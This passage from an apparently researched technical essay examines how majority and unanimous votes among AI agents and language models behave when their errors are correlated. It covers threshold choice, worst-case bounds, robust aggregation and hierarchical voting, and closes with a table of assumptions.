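Guessing explains part of this difference. If 18 models guess at random among four options, at least one is right on 99.4% of questions. A ceiling near 100% on a multiple-choice test may therefore only reflect lucky guesses, which don't help a router that cannot identify which model guessed correctly. For the written answers, which a panel of five language models judged, the all-wrong rate depended on the marking rule. It was 3.8% if one judge's approval was enough to mark an answer correct, and 24.1% if all the judges had to agree. The rate was above zero under every rule, but its size is uncertain.

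Even where the ceiling leaves room for improvement, a system may not be able to achieve it. On an easier mix of questions, Chen trained a router to choose among 15 models. The models it chose answered 90.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A language model given a summary of every model's strengths sent all the questions to the best one.

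### Dependence that varies with the true answer

In the fourth row of the opening table, the common cause produces errors in only one direction. Suppose the five agents are reviewing proposals, half of which are bad. They err independently on good proposals, but something misleads all five into approving 10% of the bad ones. Each agent still errs on 20% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones.

Unanimous approval is then right only 77% of the time, compared with 80% for a single agent's approval. If four agents approve and one objects, approval is right 99.9% of the time. Unanimous rejection is also right 99.9% of the time, because nothing misleads all the agents into rejecting. A single figure for the reliability of unanimous verdicts would hide this difference between approval and rejection.

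*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* examines how many approvals a panel should require. Raising the requirement from k to k + 1 changes the decision only on proposals with exactly k approvals. It is worth doing if

P(exactly k approvals | good) < κ × P(exactly k approvals | bad)

where κ is the ratio of bad to good proposals multiplied by the cost of accepting a bad one relative to rejecting a good one. As false acceptances become more expensive, the best requirement rises or stays the same, whatever the dependence between the votes. The number itself does depend on that dependence.

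The study collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truthfulness of answers. It estimated error rates and correlations from half the items, chose a threshold for each panel and measured the resulting losses on the other half. The average losses, multiplied by 100, were:

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
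| Lowest predicted loss, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Lowest predicted loss, with estimated correlations | 50.77 |

About four-fifths of the improvement over a simple majority came from accounting for the loss from each kind of error, which a designer can do while still assuming independence. Accounting for the correlations as well changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss by only another 1.73 points (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33). Presumably many of the changes were between thresholds that performed almost equally well.

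Assuming independence is safer for choosing a threshold than for predicting the resulting losses. Across all the thresholds tested, predictions that assumed independence explained 84% of the variation in actual losses, compared with 97% for predictions that used the correlations.

Between open-weight models of different families, the latent correlation averaged about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, so the models did not show the strong asymmetry of the five-agent example. Individual pairs showed larger differences, so a designer would still need to check a particular panel.

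### Only individual error rates

Error rates limit how often agents can be wrong together, even when nothing is known about the dependence between them. Five agents that each err on 20% of items make one error per item on average. A wrong majority requires at least three errors, so it can occur on at most a third of items. It reaches that limit if a third of items have exactly three errors each, the rest have none, and the errors are divided equally among the five agents. All five can be wrong together on at most 20% of items, because no single agent errs more often than that. Such limits are called Fréchet bounds.

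Without independence, voting is no longer guaranteed to help. If five agents each have a 20% error rate, their majority can be wrong up to 33.3% of the time. This upper bound rises with the number of agents, from 30% for three to 36% for nine, and approaches 40%. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) gives the general result that a majority's error rate never exceeds twice the average error rate of its members.

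In a more extreme case, every unanimous verdict can be wrong even when the majority is usually right. Suppose six agents are all wrong on 4% of items, and exactly one is wrong on each remaining item, with these errors split equally among the six. Each agent errs on 20% of items, as before, and the majority is right on 96%, but the agents are unanimous only on the 4% they all get wrong.

Real agents are unlikely to arrange their errors this way, so a useful guarantee needs some assumption weaker than independence. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) uses a condition called competence, which differs from Condorcet's premise of the same name. For five agents, it requires the majority to be right at least as often as it is wrong among 3–2 votes, among 3–2 and 4–1 votes combined, and among all votes.

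Competence ensures that a majority vote errs no more often than its average member. When a 3–2 vote is right, two of the five agents are wrong, so the average member's error on that item is 2/5 and the majority's is 0. When a 3–2 vote is wrong, the majority's error is higher than the average member's by the same amount. The difference is 1/5 for 4–1 votes and zero for unanimous votes. Competence ensures that the gains from right votes at least cancel the losses from wrong ones. The arrangement that produces the 33.3% violates competence because all its 3–2 votes are wrong.

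An analyst can check competence on a few hundred labelled items by counting how often the majority is right at each vote margin. This takes far less data than estimating every possible pattern of errors. But competence guarantees only that the majority does at least as well as the average member, and the best member may do much better.

### Using only the best source

A cautious designer might choose the rule that does best under the worst dependence compatible with what is known. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) proves that, with two possible states and two actions, this rule follows the single best source and ignores the others.

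The reason is easiest to see when each agent is as accurate on yes items as on no items. A weaker agent might be just a noisy copy of the best one, in which case its vote adds no information and no way of counting it can improve the result.

The theorem also covers sources with different strengths. In the paper's example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu. A treatment is worth 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Averaged over all patients, treating everyone with a cough is worth 8.5, and treating everyone without a fever is worth 6.5. Nobody knows how often the symptoms occur together, and no rule that uses both can guarantee an average above 8.5.

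With more than two actions, several sources can be useful. De Oliveira and colleagues show this by adding a treatment for flu, which fever predicts better than cough does. Using cough for one treatment decision and fever for the other guarantees a payoff of 17, compared with 15 from either symptom alone. For language models, this would favour giving each part of a task to the model that is best at it over having every model vote on every part.

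The worst case is a poor guide for a designer who has evidence about dependence. If tests show that five equally accurate agents seldom fail together, ignoring four of them wastes most of the information they provide. The theorem is more useful for showing the limits of what error rates alone can justify. De Oliveira and colleagues also find that, when two states are possible, a robust rule can always follow a unanimous recommendation. This is consistent with the six-agent example because the finding concerns which rule has the best guarantee before any votes come in, not how often unanimous verdicts are right.

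### When a larger organisation stops helping

Agents cost money, so the relevant comparison is often between many cheap agents and one agent with the same total budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models a hierarchy in which small groups vote and pass their results upward for another vote. In each group, the agents all cast the same vote with probability ρ and otherwise vote independently.

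An agent's edge is its accuracy minus its error rate. When agents are only slightly better than chance, a majority vote of three independent agents multiplies their edge by 1.5. With shared votes, the factor falls to ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ), which is 1.3 when ρ is 0.4. If a fraction ε of votes is flipped as they pass up the hierarchy, the edge is also multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The hierarchy is more accurate than its members only if the product of these two factors is above 1, which requires ε to be below about 11.5% when ρ is 0.4 and about 4.5% when ρ is 0.8. Above that limit, each added layer moves the accuracy of the final answer closer to chance.

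With ρ at 0.4 and perfect communication, each new layer triples the number of agents and multiplies the edge by 1.3, so doubling the number of agents raises the edge by about 18%. If doubling a single agent's computing budget raises its edge by more than that, the money is better spent on the single agent.

The model draws the shared vote afresh in each group, so groups do not share errors with one another. With perfect communication, a tall enough hierarchy therefore becomes infallible for any ρ below 1. This is optimistic, because a misconception common to all the agents at the bottom would survive every layer. Liu and colleagues tested their predictions only in simulations that follow the model's own assumptions, so the thresholds are more useful for explaining how gains stop than for forecasting what a particular system will do.

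### What each conclusion needs

The claim that voting beats the best member is the least secure, because it can fail even under independence if one agent is much stronger than the others. Across all 455 possible trios of 15 models, Chen found that the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that the best judge beat every method of combining votes, including methods that used the correct labels, on three of its four datasets.

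The result changed when the models were about equally accurate. Chen compared votes among three such models with votes among three samples from the best one. Errors were less correlated across the different models than across the samples (0.42 compared with 0.80), and voting among the different models was 2.7 points more accurate on average. On competition mathematics, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

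For each common conclusion, the table gives a sufficient assumption and what can happen without it. For the comparison between voting and the best member, the assumption is a rule of thumb from these experiments, not a theorem.

| Conclusion | Assumption | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| More agents make a vote more accurate | Votes are independent given the item, and accuracies above one half are at least as common as those equally far below it | Large groups can do worse than one agent |
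| Voting beats the average member | Competence: narrow votes, and then wider ones added to them, go right at least as often as wrong | The majority can err up to twice as often as its members |
| Voting beats the best member | Members are similarly accurate and fail mostly on different items | Weak members can outvote the best one |
| Unanimity is strong evidence | All agents are rarely wrong together, both on yes items and on no items | Unanimity can be weaker evidence than a split vote |
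| Joint failure is negligible | Errors are independent across the whole test, or a direct count shows a low all-wrong rate | All agents can fail together as often as the most accurate one fails |
| Weights based on accuracy are optimal | Votes are independent given the true answer, and accuracies are known | Shared errors count several times, and following one agent can be safer |
| The most accurate models form the best panel | Errors are independent, and equally likely on yes and no items | A weaker model with different errors can add more |
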